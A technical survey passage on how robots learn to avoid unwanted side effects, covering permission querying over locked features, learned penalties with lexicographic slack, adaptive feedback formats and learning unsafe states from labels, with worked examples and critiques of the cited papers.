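Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret when the user allowed each feature with a fixed probability p. MMRQ-k did better than the greedy method for intermediate values of p. With p near 0, questions rarely helped. With p near 1, the greedy method did about as well as MMRQ-k because its optimism was usually justified.

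### Finding any safe route at all

Without the long way round, the robot begins with no route it knows is safe, so the 2018 algorithm has nothing to improve on. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method, the robot asks about one feature at a time and uses each answer to choose the next question. It stops when it has permission for every change it would make on at least one route, or when the answers have ruled out every route. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

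The method uses the irreducible infeasible set, a concept from linear programming. For the robot, this is a set of unknown features, called a blocking set here for short. If all the features in the set are locked, no safe policy exists even if every other unknown feature is free, but a safe policy does exist if any one of them becomes free. In the room without the long way round, the only blocking set is the carpet and door 2. A yes to either one gives the robot a route, so it has no reason to ask about the boxes yet.

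These sets are normally used to find which constraints to drop from an unsolvable problem. Here, the robot must ask the user before dropping a constraint, and the user may refuse.

Each of the two possible endings is a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to pick items that between them touch every set in a collection:

- A safe policy exists if the user's yeses include at least one feature from every blocking set.
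- No safe policy exists if the user's noes include at least one feature from every set of changes that a dominating policy requires.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes and three relevant features. Feature 1 could be a door on both routes, feature 2 a box on the upper route, and feature 3 a box on the lower route. The blocking sets are then the door alone and the two boxes together. The sets of changes are the door with the upper box and the door with the lower box.

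The robot also needs a probability that the user will allow each change. In the example, this is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for each box. The most-likely-policy heuristic picks the route with the best chance of being safe and asks about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Here, it starts with a box. If the user allows that box, the robot asks about the door and stops after two questions. If the user refuses, it asks about the other box, and if the user allows that one, it still has to ask about the door. The average is

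0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (2 + 0.6) = 2.24 questions

It does better to start with the door. Half the time the user refuses, which blocks both routes, and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise, it asks about one box and, if necessary, the other:

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions

The door is less likely to be free than either box, but it is worth asking about first because a no settles the matter.

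The paper's shortcut for computing blocking sets is narrower than its definition, because it keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes require A and B, B and C, and A and C. Locking A and B blocks all three, and freeing either one opens a route, so A and B form a blocking set. The shortcut rejects this set because it shares two features with the first route, and it rejects every other set as well. A robot that took an empty list to mean "a safe policy exists" would stop asking too early. It would not act unsafely, because the linear program would still find no permitted plan, but anyone implementing the method should use the definition.

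### Two ways to pick the next question

Finding the best strategy requires planning for every combination of answers. Each relevant feature can be free, locked or still unknown, so n features give 3ⁿ situations, or almost 4.8 million for 14 features. Zhang and colleagues propose two heuristics for choosing the next question without planning the ones after it.

The set-cover heuristic scores each feature by how much progress the robot can expect towards either ending:

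score = (probability of yes) × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain the feature) + (probability of no) × (share of remaining route sets that contain it)

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, because it is in one of the two blocking sets and in both route sets. Each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot asks about the door, which is the best choice. If the answer is yes, it removes the blocking sets that contain the door and crosses the door off the route sets. If the answer is no, it removes the route sets that contain the door and crosses the door off the blocking sets.

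This heuristic gives both endings equal weight even when one is much more likely. Suppose the door has a 0.9 chance of being free and each box has a 0.1 chance. A safe route then exists about 17% of the time, so the robot should mostly be trying to prove there is none. The door still gets the highest score, 0.55 against 0.5, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average.

The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic takes these chances into account by estimating how many questions remain:

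estimate = P(safe policy exists) × B/b + P(none exists) × R/r

B is the number of blocking sets the robot still has to cover, and b is the largest number it can expect to cover with one question. R and r are the same quantities for the route sets. For each feature, the robot calculates the estimate after a yes and after a no, then averages the two, weighted by the probability of each answer. It asks about the feature with the lowest average.

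In this example, the estimate is about 3.3 further questions after asking about the door and 1.2 after asking about a box. The true averages are 1.71 and 1.09, so the estimates are rough but in the right order. The robot asks about a box first and needs 2.09 questions in total, on average.

Both heuristics are greedy, an approach with some theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues prove that asking about a feature later never covers more sets than asking about it now, a property called adaptive submodularity. If the robot knew in advance which ending the questioning would reach, a result by Golovin and Krause would guarantee that greedy choices are close to optimal. The robot doesn't know this, and Zhang and colleagues leave a guarantee for the combined problem to future work.

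The heuristics also don't account for the value of the resulting route. In the switch room, if the user says yes to door 2, the search ends with a route worth −11, while a yes to the carpet would have given −6. If the user is willing to answer more questions, the robot can then switch to the 2018 method. With door 2 free and one more feature to ask about, the robot would then ask about the carpet.

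### The 2020 experiments

The main tests again used a 6 by 6 grid, now with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets. Each carpet had its own random probability of being free. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 trials for each data point and compared their heuristics with the exact optimum and several simpler rules.

Both heuristics came close to the optimum. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question, while the heuristics took a small fraction of that. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic was slightly slower than the set-cover heuristic but slightly closer to the optimum. The averages in this test ranged only from about 1.5 to 3 questions, so a better rule saved the user a fraction of a question per task.

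The simpler rules did well in narrower conditions. Concentrating on covering the blocking sets was enough when most carpets were likely to be free, and concentrating on ruling out routes was enough when most were likely to be locked. Another rule was to ask about the feature whose answer was most likely to settle whether a safe policy existed. It performed about as well as the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but much worse for some ranges of probabilities.

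The last test used a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, too large for the exact method. The robot spent five seconds collecting blocking sets and route sets, then used them to choose a question. Because it might have missed some sets, it used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the benchmark, an oracle that knew all the user's preferences and asked only the questions needed to confirm them.

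### When people have to answer

Both papers used simulated users, who always answered correctly and never got tired of being asked. The safety guarantee depends on those answers. If a user mistakenly says that a feature may be changed, the robot is quite likely to change it, since it asks only about features that it would change under some circumstances.

Studies of software agents suggest that people often approve requests without thinking. When *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 participants for a study of permission prompts, only 3 said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

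Those figures support asking fewer questions, as Zhang and colleagues set out to do. However, the prompts in these studies were frequent and often badly worded, so the figures do not show how carefully people would answer one or two well-chosen questions.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the user understands the features. "May I get the carpet dirty?" is easy to understand because it names the effect. The file study found that agents usually ask the user to approve a command instead, and in 31 reports the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

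Even an obvious feature can be put in the wrong category. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats its own location as free, so it would never ask people before moving. But in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, because they worried about being startled or hurt.

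Past answers are the obvious source for the probabilities in the 2020 method. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue and is a poor basis for predicting what people want. Wrong probabilities make the questioning less efficient but don't make the robot unsafe, because it still needs an explicit yes. If it used the first set of probabilities in the three-feature example when the second set was correct, it would ask an average of 2.71 questions instead of 2.09.

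Independence matters for both efficiency and safety. If the user always feels the same way about both boxes in that example, one answer covers both, and the average number of questions under the first set of probabilities falls from 1.7 to 1.5. More seriously, a user may accept each of two changes separately but not together. A robot that asks about them one at a time would get approval for each and make both. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this by linking each request to the agent's earlier actions and showing their combined consequence.

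Counting questions also assumes that they all take the same effort to answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, the robot can choose among formats that require different amounts of effort.

### Questions written by language models

A language model can phrase a question in ordinary words, but it may not detect when one is needed. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

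To test this kind of failure, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems in which a person had more goals than the agent knew about. They gave four language models the person's plan and asked them to name all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt told them to give an answer, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave in conversation. Their answers were often wrong. The strongest model found 75% of the hidden goals in a planetary-rover domain, but it gave a complete list with no invented goals in only 52% of cases there and 12% in a satellite domain. Accuracy improved substantially in some domains when the researchers told the models to ask questions, with another language model that knew the true goals playing the person.

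In *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot puts groceries away in a refrigerator after seeing two demonstrations of how the user likes things arranged. A language model writes several preferences that would explain the demonstrations, and yes-or-no questions that would tell them apart. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. It stops asking when some plan is nearly as good as the best available one, on average, across the preferences that are still plausible. This is close to a regret criterion, but uses an average instead of the worst case.

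On 100 test cases, the system identified a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. Versions that let the language model decide what to ask and when to stop were less accurate and asked more questions. A language model again stood in for the user.

An accuracy of 58% may be tolerable when a mistake puts the milk on the wrong shelf, but it would not be for a box of glassware. When uncertainty remains about what the user wants, Wang and colleagues' robot acts on its best guess, while Zhang and colleagues' robot changes only what the user has explicitly allowed it to change.

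## Learning a side-effect penalty from feedback on actions

Zhang and colleagues' robot can predict its side effects, so it can ask about them in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues give their robot a model that covers everything its task requires, such as where the walls are and how long each step takes, but nothing about side effects. The model may include the carpet's location but not the fact that walking on it leaves dirt, so the robot can't ask for permission to dirty the carpet.

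This robot assumes that its actions are harmless until it receives feedback to the contrary, rather than treating whatever nobody has mentioned as locked. The method therefore suits only side effects that a user can tolerate a few times while the robot learns. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, appear immediately, always follow from the same action in the same state, and don't prevent the robot from finishing its task. These conditions include dirt on a carpet but exclude a cat that escapes an hour after the robot leaves a door open.

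### From feedback to a new plan

The robot learns in three steps:

1. It collects feedback on its actions, either from a person or by trying things out in a simulator.
2. It fits a model that predicts the penalty for any action in any state, including states nobody has judged.
3. It plans again, with the task first and the predicted penalty second.

The model in the second step is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the penalty, R_N(s, a), from a few features of the state. In one test, a robot pushes a box across a floor, and the model considers only whether the robot is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. The model ignores location, so a complaint about one rug applies to every rug of that kind. The floor has 225 squares, but with three kinds of surface there are only six combinations of features to learn. A cluttered home would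 have many more combinations, and the robot can't learn about rugs if its state doesn't record the surface.

### Task first, side effects second

The third step uses a lexicographic MDP, which has several reward functions in a fixed order of priority. The planner finds the best achievable value for the first reward, discards every policy that doesn't reach it, and uses the second reward to choose among the rest. Here, the first reward is for the task and the second is the learned penalty, which the robot tries to keep low.

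A strict ordering would do little for the carpet. Suppose that, in a simpler room, the robot can reach the switch in 10 steps across the carpet or 14 steps around it. The routes don't tie, so the robot crosses the carpet however much the user dislikes it. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the ordering by adding slack, the amount of the first reward that the planner may give up to improve the second. With slack δ, a policy π is acceptable if

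V* − V(π) ≤ δ

where V* is the best value the robot could get on the task alone. With a slack of 4 steps, both routes are acceptable, so the robot takes the one with the lower penalty.

The robot will use all four steps of its slack to avoid even the smallest predicted penalty, but it won't take a fifth to avoid the largest. If the penalty were subtracted from the task reward instead, a large enough penalty would justify any number of extra steps.

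Slack is also easier for a user to set than a penalty, because slack is measured in the same units as the task, such as extra seconds. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that keeping the two rewards separate prevents the feedback from corrupting a task model that has already passed its tests. The new plan may still need testing, because the detour could take the robot past boxes it has never been near.

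Some preferences also cannot be expressed by any single reward function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences in an MDP require a two-dimensional reward. It extends work by Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom from expected utility theory. Roughly, under that axiom, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is always worth accepting for some gain.

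The order of priority can also depend on the state. In Wray and colleagues' main example, a partly self-driving car prioritizes travel time when its driver is alert and reducing the effort of manual driving when the driver is tired. A household robot could prioritize avoiding side effects when it is near a shelf of glassware. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the same order in every state.

### Estimating the slack

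A user may not know how much slack the robot needs. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the robot can avoid all side effects:

1. Solve the MDP for the task alone and record the value of the best policy.
2. Remove every action that has a side effect.
3. Solve the MDP again. If it has a solution, the slack is the difference between the two values. If it has none, the slack is infinite.

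In the example, the values are −10 and −14, so the slack is 4. A user who thinks four extra steps are too many can choose a smaller slack and accept some dirt.

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with no chance of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. An infinite slack means the robot can't finish the task without causing at least one side effect.

The proof that the algorithm finds the minimum assumes that the robot knows exactly which actions have side effects, but a deployed robot has only its learned model. If that model wrongly predicts a penalty on part of the 14-step route, the estimated slack will rise, or become infinite if there is no other way around, even though a route without side effects exists.

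The algorithm also doesn't check whether a further reduction in side effects justifies the extra slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which the robot needs a slack of 50% of the optimal task value to avoid side effects completely, while a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of 3. The algorithm returns a slack of 50%, although many users would prefer the faster robot they would get with 25%. One remedy they suggest is to show the user several plans with different amounts of slack.

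### A rule that forbids the detour

So far, slack has applied to the whole route. Wray and colleagues convert it into a rule for each state, and Saisubramanian and colleagues print the same rule. Let Q(s, a) be the task value of taking action a in state s and then doing whatever is best for the task. The planner keeps action a only if

(highest Q available in s) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

Saisubramanian and colleagues use a discount factor γ of 0.95, so with a slack of 4 the robot may lose only (1 − 0.95) × 4 = 0.2 in any one state.

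The detour fails this test. Suppose the robot moves on a grid and the carpet lies directly between it and the switch. To go around, the robot must first step sideways. From there, the quickest way to the switch takes 11 more steps, for a total of 12 instead of 10. The sideways step therefore adds two steps, a loss of about 1.17 after discounting. The planner removes the sideways step, and the robot walks across the carpet.

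It doesn't help to measure the slack in discounted steps as well. The two routes then cost about 8.03 and 10.25, so the slack is 2.22 and the allowance per state falls to 0.11. In fact, if every step costs one point and always works as intended, no detour can pass with the slack that the algorithm provides:

- If the switch is n steps away, leaving the shortest route costs at least γⁿ, and it costs more if the robot does so later.
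- A detour with k extra steps has a slack of γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + … + γⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹.
- Multiplying that slack by 1 − γ gives γⁿ(1 − γᵏ), which is always less than γⁿ.

The rule is so strict because Wray and colleagues designed it for the worst case, in which the robot loses the full allowance at every step forever. Losses of 0.2, discounted at 0.95, then add up to 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, so the total never exceeds the slack. A detour concentrates its loss in one or two decisions, and the rule doesn't let the robot carry unused allowance forward to cover them. Wray and colleagues say the bound "can be relaxed, if desired", but they don't say how.

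Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, acknowledge that the rule for each state excludes too many actions and can lead to plans arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack once, to the total from the starting state. In the notation of the earlier linear program, the problem is to minimise

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) R_N(s, a)

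subject to the same constraints on how the robot moves between states, plus

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V* − δ

The detour is now allowed, because −14 is no worse than −10 − 4.

With this version, the best plan may involve chance. If the user allows a slack of only 2, the robot does best by taking the detour on a random half of its trips, which averages two extra steps. The user may be dissatisfied, since the carpet still gets dirty on the other half. Restricting the robot to plans without randomness would avoid this inconsistency, but finding the best such plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases.

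### What each kind of feedback leaves out

Suppose pushing a box over a rug deserves a penalty of 10 and pushing it over a doormat deserves 5. In the most informative feedback format that Saisubramanian and colleagues consider, the robot picks states and actions at random and a person gives the exact penalty for each. They admit that this is often unrealistic, since few people could say that pushing the box over the doormat deserves a penalty of exactly 5. In their other formats, the person gives a simple judgement or a demonstration, and the robot records a penalty of 0 for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty for the others. In the experiments, this fixed penalty is the largest penalty in the problem.

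| Format | What the person does | Penalty recorded for the doormat | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | Disapproves of every action with a side effect | 10 | How severe each side effect is |
| Lenient approval | Disapproves only of severe side effects | 0 | All mild side effects |
| Corrections | Watches the robot, stops it when necessary and names a better action | 10 | Severity, and any other acceptable action in that state |
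| Demonstration mismatch | Performs the whole task a few times | 10 if the robot would cross it where the person doesn't | Severity, and every state the person never visits |

The robot learns a lot from each correction because it learns what to do as well as what to avoid. But it also assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable, which may be wrong. If the person steers it to the left of a rug, the robot records a penalty for going right, even if the floor there is just as clear. When every action would do some damage, the person names the least harmful one, and the robot records no penalty for it. The person also has to watch the robot the whole time.

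When learning from demonstrations, the robot compares each demonstrated action with the one it would have taken and, where they differ, assumes its own action is harmful. A person who walks around an empty patch of floor out of habit therefore gives the robot false evidence that crossing it is harmful. The person's route may also be longer than the slack allows, in which case the robot can't follow it even after learning the correct penalty.

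The robot can also learn without a person, by trying random actions and receiving the penalties directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested robots that did this 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed their usual plan. They suggest using a simulator if trial and error would be risky. Someone then has to program the penalties into the simulator, which is difficult if the designers overlooked the side effects.

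### Results in box-pushing and driving

The main experiments used two tasks, each with five layouts on 15 by 15 grids. In the box-pushing task, the penalty was 10 for pushing a box over one kind of surface and 5 for another. In the driving task, a car could cross each square slowly at a cost of 2 or quickly at a cost of 1. Driving quickly through a puddle splashed water, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from real users, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

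When side effects were avoidable, corrections reduced the penalty with the fewest labels. Random queries and strict approval needed more labels, but both reduced the penalty substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well because the robot never learned about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they didn't always reduce the penalty, even when the robot received more of them. The robot learned what it needed within a reasonable number of episodes at all three rates of random exploration.

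The researchers also tested a robot that subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward. It performed poorly with a penalty model learned from random queries, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect model. This suggests that the weighted sum was more sensitive to errors in the learned penalties. The comparison is rough because Saisubramanian and colleagues had to adapt Krakovna and colleagues' method to a robot that starts with no knowledge of side effects.

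In another test, they varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated minimum. As the slack grew, the penalty tended to fall and the cost of the task changed little. Their planner probably applied slack more loosely than the printed rule states. Under that rule, the car couldn't slow down for a puddle, because doing so loses 1 unit immediately and the allowance for each state stays below 1 however many puddles there are.

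Few users of a household robot would judge 500 randomly chosen actions, and the slack test used 7,000 queries. Random selection is partly why so many labels are needed, since the robot may ask about bare floor repeatedly when it has only a handful of combinations to learn.

### Choosing what to ask and how to ask it

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, which first appeared in 2024, Anand and Saisubramanian try to make better use of a person's time. Their method, Adaptive Feedback Selection, chooses which states to ask about and which format to use. It assumes that the robot knows how likely the person is to respond in each format and how much effort a response takes. Each round has four steps:

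1. The robot groups states with similar features into clusters. In a room with vases, these might be squares without a vase, squares with a vase on carpet and squares with a vase on a hard floor.
2. It samples some states from every cluster, taking more from clusters where the latest answers contradicted its predictions.
3. It chooses one format and asks about all the sampled states.
4. It retrains its model on the answers and starts again, until it has used up its budget for questions.

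The method also lets a person say how severe a side effect is when disapproving of an action or correcting it, which removes one weakness of strict approval. In another feedback format, the person chooses the safer of two actions. This can produce false labels, because if both actions are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot records the other as unacceptable.

To measure how far answers and predictions differ, Anand and Saisubramanian use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

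D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the labels received so far and q is the model's predictions. The result is 0 when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The formula is meant for probabilities, but the labels are severity levels, so an implementation has to convert them first. When the robot samples states, it compares the new labels with the predictions it made before receiving them. A high result therefore indicates a kind of state that the model predicted incorrectly.

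The 2024 version then selects the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

where ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in that format, C(f) is the cost of a response, t is the number of the round, n_f counts earlier responses in the format and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used.

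The difficulty is V_f. Anand and Saisubramanian call it the information gain of the format and say that the robot maximises it, but the formula divides by it, so a higher gain makes a format less likely to be chosen. The difference can change the robot's decision. Take these invented values and leave out the bonus:

| | Probability of a response | Cost | V_f | Score when dividing by V_f | Score when multiplying by V_f |
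|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Corrections | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The robot asks for approval if it divides and for corrections if it multiplies.

Dividing by V_f makes sense if V_f measures what the model still has to learn. The definition supports this reading, since V_f compares the labels with the model's predictions after retraining, and a low value means the model has learned them. In that case, "information gain" is the wrong name. If Anand and Saisubramanian intended a gain, V_f should be in the numerator and should probably use the earlier predictions, as the sampling step does. V_f also starts at 0, so the printed formula is undefined in the first round. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the code that accompanies the newer version.

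### Fewer side effects, longer routes

Adaptive Feedback Selection adds the task reward and the learned penalty together instead of using slack, with equal weights in the experiments. The penalties are again 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one, and each step in the grid tasks subtracts 1 from the reward. If crossing the carpet counted as one mild side effect, the 10-step route would subtract 15 in total, so the robot would take the 14-step detour. It would cross the carpet if the detour took 16 steps. Adding the two avoids the problem with the per-state rule, but it no longer limits how much task performance the robot may give up in total.

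The 2024 version tested the method in four simulated domains:

- **Navigation:** a robot crosses a city, where driving on grass is a mild side effect and driving on grass with puddles is a severe one.
- **Vase:** a robot crosses a room, where breaking a vase is mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor.
- **Push:** a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid any damage by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1.
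- **Freeway:** a chicken in an Atari game crosses a road with ten moving cars, and being hit is a severe side effect.

The first three domains used simulated human feedback. For Freeway, the robot learned from recorded demonstrations and data on where human players looked. Across the four domains, the method's average penalties were similar to or lower than those of other ways of choosing questions. A robot that received no feedback had the highest penalties.

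The average task costs show what the robot gave up in return. The figures below are matched to the domains by their order and by whether side effects were avoidable:

| Domain | Side effects | No feedback | Adaptive Feedback Selection | Full knowledge of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Unavoidable | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vase | Unavoidable | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Push | Avoidable | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
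| Freeway | Avoidable | 61,661 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

The task cost rose by 16% in the push domain, 36% in navigation and 75% in the vase domain. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% increase. Much of that increase comes simply from avoiding the vases, since a robot with full knowledge of side effects also took 51% longer. In Freeway, by contrast, avoiding the side effect also helps with the task, because a car that hits the chicken knocks it back.

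Combining feedback formats often worked better than using one, but the best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the push domain and after them in the vase domain. This is the main argument for letting the robot choose which format to use next as it goes along.

These tests were easy for the clustering method because the vase domain has only three valid combinations of the relevant features. With three clusters, the robot could ask about every kind of state in every round. A real room has far more combinations, so a rare hazard could end up in a large cluster of harmless states.

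The newest version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, published in February 2026, adds human participants. Twelve people gave feedback in a simulated grid world, and 30 worked with a physical robot arm that had to move a block into a bin. Hitting a cardboard box on the way counted as a mild side effect, and hitting a glass bowl as a severe one. According to the paper, the robot arm study showed that the method was practical and effective. The method still assumes that any answer people give is immediate and accurate.

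### When the robot can't avoid all damage

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested box-pushing layouts in which every route to the goal caused a side effect. The estimated slack is infinite in such cases, so they set it to 15% of the expected task cost. They chose 15% because the estimates for avoidable side effects were usually within that range. Most formats performed about as well as before. Strict approval did worse because it gives mild and severe side effects the same penalty. A robot that has to push its box over either the rug or the doormat gets a penalty of 10 for both, so it has no reason to choose the doormat.

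They criticise Zhang and colleagues' locked-feature methods because the robot stops if side effects are unavoidable. They consider the methods unsuitable when the user expects the robot to finish the task with as little damage as possible. If a carpet covers the whole floor, most people would rather have a few dirty marks than a robot that won't cross the room. Their account of the 2018 method is slightly inaccurate. They say that the robot asks questions only when it has no safe plan, but in that paper it already has a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one.

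Stopping can still be the right result. The robot in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives up only after the user's answers have ruled out every route, so carrying on would mean doing something the user has just refused to allow. Telling the user that it's stuck also lets them change their mind, do the job themselves or roll up the carpet. Saisubramanian and colleagues study changes like rolling up the carpet separately, as environment shaping. Their feedback method, unlike Zhang and colleagues' approach, only penalizes disapproved actions, so the robot will still take one if every alternative is worse or exceeds the slack. That is reasonable when the action would muddy a carpet, but not when it would break a box of glassware.

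The choice therefore depends on how bad the side effect is. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept this limit and say that avoiding safety-critical side effects may have to come before the task. But a robot with that order of priorities can satisfy the first one perfectly by standing still, which causes no side effects. Miura and colleagues prove that there is a best plan that reaches the goal if never reaching it has an infinite cost on the first objective. A robot that puts side effects first doesn't meet that condition, so it needs a separate requirement to finish the task whenever a safe plan exists, like the minimum that Zhang and colleagues' 2020 linear program sets for reaching the goal.

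## Learning a set of unsafe states from labels

Saisubramanian and colleagues' robot learns penalties that only discourage it from an action. To obey a hard constraint, a robot needs to know which states it must never enter. A user can label some states or whole runs as safe or unsafe, and the robot can train a model to predict the rest. But the labels don't include reasons, and they will cover only a small share of the situations the robot might meet.

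### What one label leaves open

Suppose the robot breaks a vase and dirties the carpet on its way to the switch, and the user labels the resulting state unsafe. If the starting state was safe and nothing else relevant changed, four rules fit the label. Labels on two more states would tell them apart:

| Rule | Vase broken, carpet clean | Vase intact, carpet dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vase matters | Unsafe | Safe |
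| Only the carpet matters | Safe | Unsafe |
| Either change is unacceptable | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Only the two together are unacceptable | Safe | Safe |

Each of these labels eliminates two of the four rules, so the robot needs both. If three features change, there are six other combinations to label and 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit. If four change, there are 14 combinations and 16,384 rules.

Assumptions about the user reduce these numbers. If an extra change never makes an unsafe state safe, only 18 of the 64 rules remain possible. If the user's rule is a list of locked features, only seven remain, and three more labels are enough to identify the rule, each on a state with a single changed feature.

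A single feature mark, such as "Don't break the vase", is enough to explain the original label. It doesn't settle whether the carpet matters too, but the robot can ask about that separately. Safe labels can also be very informative. If further changes never make an unsafe state safe, a safe label on the state with both changes would have shown that changing the vase, the carpet or both is safe.

Some ambiguity is harmless. In the switch room, the box 1 route changes both box 1 and door 2. If the user rejects that route but accepts the door route, the user objects either to moving the box at all or only to moving it and opening the door together. The robot doesn't need to resolve this for the current task, because it has no reason to move the box without also opening the door, but the difference could matter in a later task.

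### Turning labels into a set

A classifier gives each state s a score f(s), which can be any number, and converts it into a probability that the state is unsafe:

p(s) = σ(f(s)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s)))

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss over the labelled states:

L = −Σ [ y log p(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(s)) ]

where y is 1 if the user labelled the state unsafe and 0 if the user labelled it safe. An unsafe state adds 0.11 to the loss if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the classifier gives it 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

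A threshold c then turns the probabilities into a learned unsafe set:

U = { s : p(s) ≥ c }

If the probabilities are accurate and entering an unsafe state is nine times as bad as needlessly avoiding a safe one, c should be 0.1.

The threshold also determines how to classify states that the labels leave ambiguous. Suppose a simple classifier's score is a constant plus one weight for each changed feature, and training favours small weights, as is common. If the classifier sees only the safe starting state and an unsafe state with both a broken vase and a dirty carpet, it gives the two changes equal weight. It then assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to a state with only one of these changes. Both such states join the unsafe set if c is 0.3, but neither does if c is 0.7. Bennett and colleagues' agent would avoid both, because each is unsafe under at least one rule that fits the labels.

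Some methods don't use labels. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes one that estimates whether a state resembles those an expert visited.

### One label for a whole run

Labelling individual states takes a lot of time, and some objections are to a sequence of states rather than to any one of them. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. The same deviation may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A fixed limit on time spent outside the lane would get some of these cases wrong, but a person watching the drive can still accept or reject it.

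When a person rejects a run, the robot has to work out which steps were to blame, a problem known as credit assignment. Low and colleagues assume that a run which has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. The probability that it is still acceptable can then only fall as the run continues, and their method, TraCeS, writes this probability as a product with one factor per step:

P(acceptable up to step t) = q₀ × q₁ × … × q_t

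Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means that the step added little suspicion, while a factor near 0 marks a likely culprit. The negative logarithm of each factor serves as the cost of that step. With invented probabilities, a rejected run in the switch room might look like this:

| Step | Probability that the run is acceptable so far | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
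| Open door 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Move box 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Turn off the switch | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This run alone can't show whether the door or the box was responsible, because any factors with the same product would fit it equally well. Other runs can help separate them. If the robot also opened door 2 in many accepted runs, the factor for opening it has to stay near 1, so moving the box must account for this run's label. If the robot always opened the door and moved the box in the same runs, the vase-and-carpet problem would arise again.

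A recurrent neural network produces the factors. It processes a run one step at a time and keeps a short summary of what has happened so far. It trains on the same cross-entropy loss, applied to the product of the factors. Because each step's factor depends on this summary, the network doesn't strictly learn a set of states. In the paper's speed-limit tasks, the hidden rule allows 25 steps above the limit, so the 26th breaks the rule even if it looks exactly like the first.

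The assumption that a run can't recover also excludes revertible features. For example, a user who only wants door 2 closed at the end would reject the run while the door was open but accept it once the robot closed the door.

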